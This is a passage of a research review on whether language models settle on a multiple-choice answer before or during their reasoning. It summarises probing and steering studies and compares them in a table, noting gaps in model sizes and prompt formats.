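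The size of the model seems to matter. Boppana and colleagues ran the same probes on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On those with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy improved little until late in the reasoning. Han and colleagues found something similar in the 7-billion version. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe was right 29.4 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 26.7. Their probe looked at only 64 tokens, so the comparison is rough.

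In Qwen3-8B, however, Han and colleagues could read the final answer before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter. They trained their probe on the model's own answers and tested it on 102 questions that the model got wrong. It predicted the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent, so the signal clearly tracks the model's choice. This signal comes from tokens inside the reasoning, though, and the signal at the end of the options still needs this kind of test. Han and colleagues also tried to steer answers in another model, but the attempt failed their checks, so they draw no causal conclusion from it.

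In arithmetic, an early readable signal doesn't necessarily mean the model has settled on an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) asked models directly for their answer at successive points in the reasoning. The answer changed a lot and usually became stable and correct only near the end, although probes could read the carried digits much earlier. The paper counts a model as committed only from the point after which its direct answer stays correct. For multiple choice, it would be better to require that the answer stays the same, since a model can commit to a wrong option.

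In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found, by contrast, that a simple probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool, in some cases before the model had produced any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction flipped the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Reasoning models can therefore hold some decisions early and in a form that affects what they do. But deciding whether to call a tool differs from answering a multiple-choice question, because the model chooses between two actions and has no list to compare or letter to look up. The strength of the steering effect is also very uncertain, given how widely the results varied.

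For hard questions, the options may shape the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without showing them the options before they reasoned. Current reasoning models were especially good at using the options, for instance by working backwards from them or ruling out unlikely ones. A model that eliminates options in writing chooses its answer over the course of the text, so its internal state at the end of the options would hold at most a starting point.

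### Which models and formats researchers have covered

| Study | Models | Options | Where they looked | Did they change internal states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla 70B | 4 | Mostly the last token | Yes |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Olmo, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 (1.5B to 8B) | 4 | Last token | Yes |
| Mueller and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 (0.5B to 8B) | 4 | Last token and the correct letter | Yes |
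| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 (4B to 12B) | 4 | Last token and the options | Yes |
| Wong and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-8B | 4 | Options, end of options, answer prefix | Yes |
| *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | Heads that write the letter | No |
| Cox and colleagues | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, GPT-OSS (1.5B to 20B) | 2 | Just before the reasoning | Yes, but only after the prompt |
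| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 671B, its smaller versions, GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | During the reasoning | No |

The evidence is thinnest for the end of the options, where only Wong and colleagues both read and changed the winner signal. They used two models with at most 8 billion parameters and one prompt template. When they shuffled the labels and plotted the states at the letters again, Llama's plot was still organised by place in the list, but Qwen's changed substantially. Qwen seems to mix an option's place with the alphabetical order of its letter, so a result about list position in one model may not carry over to the other in the same form.

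Chinchilla, from 2022, is the largest model in which any study in the table patched states. The most capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, date from 2025, and the only evidence on them comes from probes on their reasoning. None of these studies tests whether a current large model, asked for a letter straight away, has picked its answer by the end of the list of options.

The range of prompt formats is nearly as narrow. Most of the studies use four options with letters in order, and the prompts that differ mainly change the letters. Longer lists would be especially useful for testing the position pointer, since position is least precise in the middle of a sequence and a list of four has almost no middle.
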